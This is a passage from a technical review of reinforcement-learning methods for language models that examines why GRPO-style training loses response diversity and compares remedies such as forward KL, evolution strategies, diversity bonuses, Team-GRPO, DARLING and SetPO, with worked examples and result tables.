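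Chen and colleagues are therefore right that the aggregate decline does not prove that training adds nothing, but their own evidence for new abilities is weak. Not every model shows a decline. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, and its average pass@$k$ over seven benchmarks rose from 65.4% to 67.7%, with $k$ between 8 and 64. The average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 55.1% to 51.8% on the same benchmarks.

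### Evolution strategies against GRPO

Training a population of models might preserve variety that a single policy may lose by reinforcing its own samples. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model, add different random noise to each copy's parameters, and score the copies on the task. The update is the average of the noise vectors, weighted by the copies' scores, so it requires no gradients.

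Ba and colleagues compared the method, using 32 noisy copies, with GRPO, using groups of eight responses, and gave both the same amount of compute. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six tasks. They trained a fourth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on harder mathematics and tested it on four benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
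|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies gave every model a higher pass@32 and a lower pass@1 than GRPO did. Some of the difference could be because they trained the models less thoroughly, although the parameters ended at least 40 times as far from their starting values as they did with GRPO. Using evolution strategies for the first half of training and GRPO for the second gave the DeepSeek model a pass@1 of 52.3 and a pass@32 of 79.2. This was nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1, with a better pass@32. The same sequence lowered Llama's pass@32 to 76.5, which was worse than with GRPO alone.

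In theory, a varied population finds more solutions than a uniform one. Suppose one model solves a problem 10% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. One attempt from each gives a 55% chance of at least one success, compared with 51% for two attempts from a model that solves it 30% of the time. But training ends with one model, so Ba and colleagues must assume that the update preserves enough of the population's advantage.

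The comparison provides little evidence about how absolute and relative signals differ, because both methods subtract a mean reward and divide by a standard deviation. Evolution strategies reached higher training rewards with this normalisation than without it.

### Training on the model's own majority

Spread scaling has a clearer effect when the reward itself favours common answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards each answer that matches the most frequent one in its group. It therefore needs no verifier, but training removes the right answer if the majority is wrong.

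A bonus for rare answers can prevent this, and Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large it must be. Suppose that $G-1$ responses give the leading answer and earn 1, and one response gives another answer and earns 0. Each response also receives $c$ times the negative logarithm of its answer's share of the group. The rare answer's bonus is larger by $c\ln(G-1)$, so its total is higher if

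$$c>\frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

This threshold is 0.51 for groups of eight. Spread scaling does not change it if the bonus is part of the reward, because the division affects the bonus and the agreement reward equally. If the algorithm adds the bonus after the division, only the agreement reward is magnified. Its standard deviation in this group is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, or 0.33, so the bonus must be about three times as large, with $c$ above 1.55. For a policy that still gives many different answers, the threshold is slightly lower, about 1.38.

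Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of the model's answers to it were the same. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess had collapsed. With $c=0.6$, the share was at most 2% if the bonus was added before the division and 62% to 77% if it was added after. When they varied $c$, they found a threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 for one added after.

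The early bonus prevented collapse and preserved correct answers that training would otherwise have removed. It raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%. When a separate model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 52.6% without the bonus and 56.9% with it. The untrained model reached 60.3%, so training was not worthwhile on these problems even with the bonus.

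Their theory also predicts that collapse is easier to prevent than to undo. The prediction comes from a model with a simpler reward and a term that pulls the policy towards giving all $n$ possible answers equally often. Only collapsed policies are stable when the term's coefficient is below $1/n$, and only the uniform policy is stable when it is above $n/(4(n-1))$. For ten answers, these boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28, and between them the outcome depends on the starting policy. Terms that treat all answers alike also preserve the answers' ranking by probability, so in this model they cannot make a correct answer overtake a more common wrong one.

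### Remedies and their evidence

The usual KL penalty only weakly discourages loss of variety because it averages over the policy's own responses. Suppose the reference model gives responses $a$ and $b$ each half the time. As the policy abandons $b$, the usual divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead and grows without limit. When the policy gives $b$ only 1% of the time, the usual divergence is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61.

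Li and colleagues base a method on this difference. Before training, they divide the problems by how often the model already solves them. They use only a forward KL term for the problems it mostly solves, which acts as rehearsal of its old solutions, and only the reward for the rest. The table compares their method with other remedies, giving single-attempt accuracy followed by pass@$k$. For SQL, the single attempt uses the most likely token at each step.

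| Remedy | Test | Untrained | Standard training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL penalty (Wang and colleagues) | Five mathematics benchmarks, $k$ = 16 or 256 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 44.5 / 75.1 |
| Anchoring (Wang and colleagues) | The same | 27.7 / 77.0 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 50.7 / 78.1 |
| Usual KL penalty (Li and colleagues) | Spider SQL queries, $k$ = 16 | 71.0 / 93.2 | 73.0 / 80.6 | 71.0 / 80.6 |
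| Forward KL with rehearsal (Li and colleagues) | The same | 71.0 / 93.2 | 73.0 / 80.6 | 77.4 / 85.7 |
| Novelty ranking (Zhou and colleagues) | AIME 2025, $k$ = 16 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |

The evidence for forward KL is strongest outside the training distribution. The SQL models were trained on a different dataset, Bird, and on its test pass@16 was 71.6% with forward KL and 71.8% with the usual penalty, both below the untrained model's 75.0%. On mathematics, which these models were not trained on, average pass@$k$ was 61.0% with forward KL, 48.5% with the usual penalty and 60.4% before training. But the method changes both the divergence and the treatment of solved problems, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Vojnovic and Yun also showed that GRPO's own estimate of the penalty can behave differently from the usual KL divergence.

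Anchoring acts only when a response is wrong. It moves the lost probability towards the eight most likely tokens under the reference model, excluding the penalised token. On Llama-3.2-3B, this raised average pass@$k$ from 43.8% to 47.1%, still far below the untrained model's 55.1%.

REPO, a method by Petrenko and colleagues for preserving entropy, subtracts from each token's advantage an amount that grows with the token's log-probability, and adjusts the strength of this term to hold entropy near its initial level. It outperformed GRPO, and models that kept more entropy throughout training generally scored higher, though this pattern was clearer on AppWorld than on mathematics. However, the team's best AppWorld result, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one, came from plain RLOO with better numerical precision and no entropy term. Updating on fresh responses may be the simpler remedy.

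EVOL-RL, the method behind the table's last row, uses novelty as part of selection. It first divides the responses by majority vote. Responses with the majority answer earn between 0.5 and 1, and the others earn between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, a response earns more if its reasoning differs more from the rest. Novelty therefore can't raise a minority answer's reward above a majority answer's. When all the responses give the same answer, though, novelty causes all the variation in reward, and spread scaling gives it full weight.

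EVOL-RL also includes an entropy term and a higher upper clipping limit. Zhou and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured pass@16 on AIME 2024. With training on MATH-500, removing novelty lowered the result most, from 43.2% to 27.0%. With training on AIME 2024 itself, removing the higher clipping limit lowered it most, from 40.9% to 26.7%. The combination works better than TTRL, but no single part accounts for the gain in both settings.

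Training less is the least compute-intensive way to preserve variety. When Chen and colleagues stopped a REINFORCE variant after five passes instead of 20, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 77.4% rather than 73.7%, but pass@1 was 2.2 points lower.

### When the convergence is premature

If two methods solve a problem equally well and a policy always uses the same one, it has converged, but not prematurely, because there was no better solution to find or make more likely. Neither low entropy nor a count of distinct answers can distinguish this from premature convergence.

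Petrenko and colleagues apply the term to training that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@$k$. This use is reasonable when the lost solutions were the policy's best. The clearest examples are TTRL runs that replace a right answer with a wrong majority answer, and the 32 problems that a base model solved at least five times in 256 attempts but its trained version never solved. In both cases the policy could already produce a better response, and training made it rarer.

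The loss may not be permanent, because a policy almost never reduces a response's probability to zero. But sampling may not find a response that has become rare: a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of yielding no success in 256 attempts. Further training is a more direct test of whether the lost variety was useful. When Petrenko and colleagues took models trained on mathematics and trained them further on AppWorld, the GRPO model did significantly worse than the DAPO and REPO models, which had kept more entropy. The same happened, on average over three runs, when the order of the tasks was reversed. A policy can therefore score well on its first task and still have converged prematurely, because it has lost responses it would need to learn the next one.

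## Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

A developer who wants varied responses can give each response a bonus for differing from the others in its group, for giving a rare answer, or for helping the group match a target such as the spread of opinion in a survey. Each response's reward then depends on the other responses in its group, so the proof that centring leaves the average update unchanged no longer applies. Centring can cancel much of the bonus, or all of it in groups of two.

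### Fitness sharing

Designers of genetic algorithms had a similar aim when they wanted a population to occupy several peaks at once. Their methods for this are known as niching. The most widely used is fitness sharing, which Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, trace to Holland and to later work by Goldberg and Richardson. It divides each individual's fitness by a niche count, which measures how crowded its surroundings are:

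$$f_i^{\text{shared}}=\frac{f_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\sum_j \mathrm{Sh}(d_{ij})$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between individuals $i$ and $j$. The sharing function $\mathrm{Sh}$ is 1 for identical individuals and falls to 0 at a distance called the niche radius. The method's main weakness is that choosing this radius requires knowing roughly how far apart the peaks are.

Suppose 300 individuals sit on two peaks with heights of 10 and 5, and each individual's niche count is the number of individuals on its peak. With 200 individuals on the higher peak and 100 on the lower one, everyone has a shared fitness of 0.05 (10/200 and 5/100), so neither peak has an advantage. According to *A Niched Pareto Genetic Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization* (Horn, Nafpliotis and Goldberg, 1994), the goal of fitness sharing is to distribute the population across peaks in proportion to their heights.

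Whether the population settles there depends on the selection scheme. The shared fitness values on a peak add up to its height, no matter how many individuals occupy it, so proportionate selection restores the 200-to-100 split in one generation on average. But in a binary tournament, the individual with the higher shared fitness wins, however small its lead. Starting from 190 individuals on the higher peak, the expected numbers on that peak in the next four generations are about 260, 225, 168 and 242.

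Horn and colleagues report that this simple combination of sharing and tournaments behaves chaotically, and they adopt a remedy that calculates niche counts from the partly filled next generation. In Sareni and Krähenbühl's tests, tournaments with this remedy still failed to form stable subpopulations, and proportionate selection with stochastic universal sampling worked best.

### Spite in small populations

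Comparison with others creates a different problem in small populations, because an individual can get ahead by harming its competitors. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that a strategy able to resist invasion in a finite population is "spiteful", meaning that it lowers competitors' payoffs as well as raising the player's own. This tendency grows as the population shrinks.

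Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, explains the result by an artificial game in which each of $n$ players tries to maximise its own payoff minus the average payoff of the others:

$$\pi_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\pi_j$$

In this formula $\pi_i$ is a payoff, not a probability. Ireland gives an example with four players in two separate games. When everyone uses the usual strategy, each player gets 2. One player then tries a new strategy, which gives that player −1 and the opponent −10. The two players in the other game still get 2 each. The three players using the usual strategy now average −2, so the new strategy has the higher average payoff and can spread, even though it reduced its own player's payoff from 2 to −1.

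Ireland's expression becomes the RLOO advantage when payoffs are replaced with rewards. This is harmless for ordinary rewards, because a response does not affect the rewards of the others in its group, but with a diversity bonus it does.

### How a response changes its own baseline

Gao and colleagues divide a response's influence into two parts. Its own value is the reward it can expect for itself, and its externality is the total reward its groupmates can expect when it is in the group:

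$$\mathrm{own}(y)=\mathbb{E}[r_1\mid y_1=y],\qquad \mathrm{ext}(y)=\sum_{j=2}^{G}\mathbb{E}[r_j\mid y_1=y]$$

For ordinary rewards, the externality is the same for every response, so it drops out of the average update. If the reward favors responses that differ from the rest of the group, the externality depends on the response, because repeating a common answer lowers the other responses' rewards and giving a rare one raises them.

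Because the groupmates' rewards now depend on $y_i$, they no longer vanish from the average update, and centring gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i\big]=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\mathrm{own}(y_i)-\frac{1}{G-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y_i)\Big)g_i\Big]$$

where $g_i$ is again the direction that makes response $i$ more likely. A response that raises its groupmates' rewards also raises its own baseline, which lowers its advantage. RLOO has the same problem. It leaves the response's own reward out of the baseline, but the rewards that remain still depend on that response.

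The gradient of the group's average reward, by contrast, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{own}(y_i)+\mathrm{ext}(y_i))\,g_i\big]$$

The weight on the externality is therefore +1 in the true gradient and $-1/(G-1)$ under centring. It is 0 under REINFORCE with a baseline that does not depend on the group, because each response is credited only with its own reward. Gao and colleagues call training with centring a zero-sum tournament, since a response can raise its own centred reward by lowering the rewards of the others in its group.

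A designer might reasonably want a weight other than +1, such as 0, which credits each response as if the others in its group were fixed. It is hard to think of a purpose that calls for a negative weight on variety. Gao and colleagues argue that most of these methods are meant to have a weight of +1, because their developers evaluate them by properties of a whole set of responses, such as pass@$k$ or coverage.

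### How much of a diversity bonus survives

Suppose each response's reward is its quality plus a bonus of $\lambda$ times its average distance from its groupmates. Let $\bar d(y)$ be the expected distance between response $y$ and a random response from the policy. The response's own bonus is then $\lambda\bar d(y)$ on average. Its distance from each of its $G-1$ groupmates also enters that groupmate's bonus with weight $\lambda/(G-1)$, so the bonus part of its externality is also $\lambda\bar d(y)$, apart from a constant.

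The true gradient counts both and gives $\bar d(y)$ a weight of $2\lambda$. Centring subtracts $1/(G-1)$ of the externality and leaves $\lambda(G-2)/(G-1)$. The fraction that survives is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

| Group size | Weight on the externality under centring | Share of the bonus that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 | −1/7 | 3/7 |
| Very large | 0 | 1/2 |

REINFORCE keeps half the bonus at every group size, so centring approaches REINFORCE as groups grow, but it does not reach the true gradient. Bonuses that depend on three responses at a time lose more. Centring keeps 1/9 of such a bonus in groups of four and 5/21 in groups of eight.

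For example, in a group of two responses, both earn the same bonus because distance is symmetric, so subtracting the mean removes it. Two equally good answers get an advantage of zero whether they are identical or completely different. Dividing by the standard deviation afterwards cannot restore the bonus.

Multiplying quality by distance, as several methods do, can even make the bonus counterproductive. If the reward is $q_i(1+\lambda d)$, where $q_i$ is the response's quality and $d$ is the distance between the two responses, the centred advantage in a group of two is

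$$A_1=\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d)$$

If two answers have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7 and are a distance of 1 apart, their advantages without a diversity bonus are +0.1 and −0.1. With $\lambda=2$, the advantages become +0.3 and −0.3, so training pushes three times as hard against the second good answer because it differs from the first.

### Crediting each response with its effect on the group

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, compares the group's total reward with what the total would have been without the response. If $R(\mathcal G)$ is the total reward of group $\mathcal G$, the advantage is

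$$A_i=R(\mathcal G)-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\mathcal G\setminus\{y_i\})$$

The factor $G/(G-1)$ makes up for the smaller size of the reduced group. That group excludes $y_i$, so its total is a valid baseline under Williams's condition, and the average update follows the true gradient.

Suppose two of three responses are identical and have a quality of 1, while the third is different and has a quality of 0.4. Each response's reward is its quality plus the share of the other responses that differ from it, so the rewards are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4. Centring these rewards gives each copy an advantage of +0.033, which reinforces it, and the third response −0.067, which discourages it. The group's total reward is 4.4. Without the third response, the copies would get only 1 each, so Team-GRPO gives the third response 4.4 − 3/2 × 2 = +1.4. Without one of the copies, the remaining two responses would get 3.4 in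 total, so each copy gets 4.4 − 3/2 × 3.4 = −0.7.

In a group of two, removing one response leaves the other without groupmates, so its diversity is undefined. In that case, Team-GRPO estimates the baseline from the remaining response and the rest of the batch. For bonuses built from pairwise distances, the correction needs only a little arithmetic on distances the trainer has already computed. If a language model judges the whole group at once, the correction needs $G$ more judgments per group.

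The correction also adds noise. For a diversity bonus and one random policy, Gao and colleagues calculate that, after adjusting for step size, Team-GRPO's update has 5.3 times the variance of RLOO's in groups of three, 1.7 times in groups of four and 2.1 times in groups of eight. Averaging over more prompts reduces this variance but not RLOO's bias. RLOO's average update differed from the true gradient by 64% in groups of four and 39% in groups of eight.

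A small experiment with Qwen3.5-9B tested which policy each method converges to. In each response, the model chose one of four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and earned a bonus equal to the share of other responses in the group that chose a different option. The table shows the probability of choosing the best option after 500 steps.

| Training signal | $G$ = 2 | $G$ = 4 | $G$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
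| Centring | 100% | 88% | 80% |
| Spread scaling | – | 70% | 72% |
| REINFORCE | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Team-GRPO | 54% | 53% | 54% |

The policy that maximises this group reward chooses the best option 53.75% of the time. Where the theory gives an exact formula for the final policy, the trained probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.018 in total over the four options. Spread scaling has no such formula, and here it preserved more variety than centring.

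Clipping and reusing batches make little difference to these predictions. In simulations with up to eight passes over each batch, the final policies stayed within 0.074 of the predicted ones, measured by the same total. The predictions for centring and Team-GRPO differ by at least 0.50.

### Matching the spread of human opinion

GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. A well-trained model should give each answer as often as people in that country do, rather than always giving the most popular one.

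The reward for an answer was twice its share among the country's respondents, minus the share of other responses in the group with the same answer. The average reward over the group is highest when the policy matches the country's distribution. In a group of two, the penalty for agreement is the same for both responses, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it and leaves only the reward for popular answers.

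The table shows the answer shares each method should end with, according to Gao and colleagues' formula, for a country split 60–40 on a question with two answers. The last column gives the squared error measured on 510 unseen questions after 200 steps. Squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's answer shares and the country's.

| Training signal | Group size | Predicted split | Squared error |
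|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.197 |
| Centring | 2 | 100–0 | 0.491 |
| Centring | 4 | 80–20 | 0.181 |
| Centring | 8 | 73–27 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | any | 70–30 | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60–40 | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 60–40 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60–40 | 0.077 |

Centring in groups of two raised the model's error to two and a half times its level before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer. Spread scaling did no better, with an error of 0.508 in groups of two and 0.207 in groups of four. For this reward, the usual group baseline (centring) had a higher error at every group size than REINFORCE, whose baseline ignores the group.

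### Ten answers to the same prompt

NoveltyBench is closer to ordinary use than the opinion task, which has a known target and one-letter answers. It samples ten responses to each open-ended prompt and counts how many are meaningfully different. Its utility score adds up the quality of the responses that differ from earlier ones, giving later responses less weight.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 prompts from real users for 150 steps, with three random seeds. The reward was $q(1+2D)$, where $q$ is a reward model's score and $D$ is the average distance between the response and the other responses in its group, measured with a text-embedding model. The table shows results on 400 test prompts.

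| Training signal | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| Centring, $G$ = 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, $G$ = 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| Centring, $G$ = 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, $G$ = 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with centring in groups of two answered 23 in seven of ten samples. The Team-GRPO model named six different primes.

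The formula for groups of two predicts that a larger diversity bonus will not help centring. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 reduced the number of distinct answers from 3.19 to 2.65 under centring, but increased it from 4.01 to 4.56 under Team-GRPO. Even with the best value of $\lambda$, centring had a utility of 3.83, below that of the untrained model.

Centring also moved the policy more than twice as far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, so part of its loss of variety could come from faster training. At equal KL divergence in groups of two, Team-GRPO's lead in distinct answers fell from 1.91 to 1.12. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had no role in training, also rated the Team-GRPO responses as more varied and higher in utility.

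Centring did produce better single answers, as the last column shows. A user who reads only one reply would probably prefer the centred model. Team-GRPO is better for someone who wants several options, which the diversity bonus was meant to provide.

### When the usual estimator works

In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) dispute that group-dependent rewards need a new estimator. They argue that the ordinary policy gradient remains unbiased as long as rewards are finite and neither the reward formula nor any randomness in it depends on the model's parameters. Their method, GAPO, uses a reward for the whole group in GRPO and changes nothing else.

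The principle they cite is correct, but it applies when every response's gradient is multiplied by the group's total reward. GRPO instead multiplies each gradient by that response's own reward minus the group mean, and the conditions are not sufficient for that case.

GAPO nevertheless worked well in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5 models to pick an item from a list, rewarding valid items more when they were rare in the group and giving invalid answers a reward of −1. The 32-billion-parameter model then chose almost evenly from lists on new topics. When asked 500 times for one example of a category, such as a city or a celebrity, it gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24 before training. It also wrote more varied poems and dialogues, and its accuracy on standard benchmarks did not fall.

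Gao and colleagues' theory helps explain this success. GAPO used groups of 32, in which 15/31 of the bonus remains. More importantly, all valid items were equally good, so nothing pulled the policy away from an even split. In that case, a weakened bonus leads to the same result as the full one. In the opinion task, the answers had unequal targets, and the weakened penalty could not offset the pull towards the most popular answer.

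If the bonus is symmetric, meaning that two responses gain equally from their difference, a developer can also compensate for the loss by enlarging it. For pairwise bonuses the necessary factor is

$$\frac{2(G-1)}{G-2}$$

which is 3 in groups of four and 7/3 in groups of eight. RLOO with the enlarged bonus then gives exactly the same advantages as Team-GRPO in every group. In the four-option experiment, tripling the bonus in groups of four brought centring to a 54% share for the best option. No factor works in groups of two, because nothing remains to enlarge.

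Quality-weighted bonuses are harder to repair. If two different responses have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7, multiplying each quality by the distance gives the first a larger bonus. Part of the bonus therefore moves reward from one response to the other without changing the total. This transfer does not affect the true gradient, but centring amplifies it by $G/(G-1)$. A larger bonus also increases the transfer.

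In exact calculations for small examples with graded quality and distance, centring with the best coefficient achieved 11% of Team-GRPO's result in groups of two, 89% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight. Careful tuning may therefore recover most of the benefit at the group sizes most developers use.

The amount lost without tuning depends on the reward. The next table shows the group reward reached by centring as a percentage of that reached by Team-GRPO, again from exact calculations.

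| What the reward measures | $G$ = 2 | $G$ = 4 | $G$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a target distribution | −31% | 67% | 75% |
| Quality times distance | 83% | 90% | 96% |
| Correctness times the number of strategies | 67% | 53% | 44% |
| Valid answers that only one response gives | 3% | 94% | 40% |
| Distinct valid answers, credit split among those who gave them | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one success, credit split among the correct responses | 100% | 100% | 100% |

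The last row is pass@$G$, for which centring reaches the optimum at every size. A correct response always receives a higher reward than a wrong one, and the best policy is to answer correctly every time. How the credit is divided matters, because if every member of a successful group received the full point, all rewards in the group would be equal and centring would give no update.

Centring is better than Team-GRPO when the reward is a response's share of the wins within its group. These shares always add up to the same total, so Team-GRPO, which maximises the total, would have an average update of zero. Centring still favours responses that beat their groupmates, which is the purpose of a win reward.

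### Three ways to define a good set

Many methods still put group-dependent rewards into the standard GRPO formula. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) penalises a story if its genre, style or tone is common in its group, then standardises the rewards within the group. *Creative Priming* (2026) standardises the product of quality and diversity in the same way in its baselines. Other methods design the objective or the credit assignment around sets of responses.

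DARLING rewards responses that are both good and different in meaning. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to detect whether two responses mean the same thing, and multiply each response's quality score by the share of groupmates that differ from it. If only two of four jokes rely on the same pun, those two keep 2/3 of their quality score and the others keep all of it. DARLING centres the rewards but does not scale them by their spread.

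In practice this reward preserved variety well, although according to Gao and colleagues' theory it should lose much of its effect. Li and colleagues trained two Llama models with groups of eight and compared DARLING with GRPO that rewarded only quality.

| Model and training | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench | Win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 8B, GRPO on quality | 2.08 | 48.7% |
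| Llama 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 70B, GRPO on quality | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

This is better than the result for centring in groups of eight in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where distinct answers fell from 4.33 to 3.51. The two studies used different models and reward models, but the form of the bonus may also matter. Under DARLING, a response that says the same as all the others in its group gets no reward, however good it is, whereas under $q(1+2D)$ it still gets its full quality score. A bonus as strong as DARLING's can lose more than half its weight and still prevent collapse. Li and colleagues did not compare DARLING with a corrected estimator, so their results do not show how much more variety the same reward could have produced.

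*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole set of responses by multiplying its average reward by the diversity of its strategies. A language model identifies the strategies by sorting the responses into clusters. All responses in a set get the same credit, so a failed attempt can get a positive advantage if it adds a new strategy to a set that also contains successes. A set in which every attempt fails scores zero, however varied it is.

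Poly-EPO avoids sampling many separate sets by drawing one larger group of responses and forming smaller sets from it. Eight responses, for example, can form 70 different sets of four. Each response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. Orney and colleagues prove that the resulting update follows the true gradient of the set's score, up to a constant factor. They report gains in pass@$k$ of up to 20% on mathematics.

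The method needs more samples per prompt than each set contains, so it cannot train on sets of two when each prompt has only two samples. On the opinion task, Poly-EPO and Team-GRPO had nearly the same error where both could run: 0.078 and 0.074, respectively, with four samples, and 0.074 and 0.077 with eight.

To encourage varied solutions, *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits each response with the diversity it adds to its group. The diversity of a set is the average of $-\log(1+m)$ over its responses, where $m$ is a response's average similarity to the rest of the set. A response's credit is the diversity of the full group minus the diversity of the group without it. If two of three solutions are identical and the third has nothing in common with them, the third gets +0.42 and each of the identical ones gets −0.27.

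SetPO multiplies this credit by a coefficient and adds it to the GRPO advantage after normalisation, so neither centring nor spread scaling affects it. When every solution in a group is correct, the GRPO advantages are zero and only the diversity credit contributes to the update. Training can then preserve different correct methods on problems the policy already solves. The GRPO advantages are also zero when every solution is wrong, and the credit then favours unusual attempts whether or not they are promising.

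Adding SetPO to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO raised accuracy less, from 51.7% to 53.8%.
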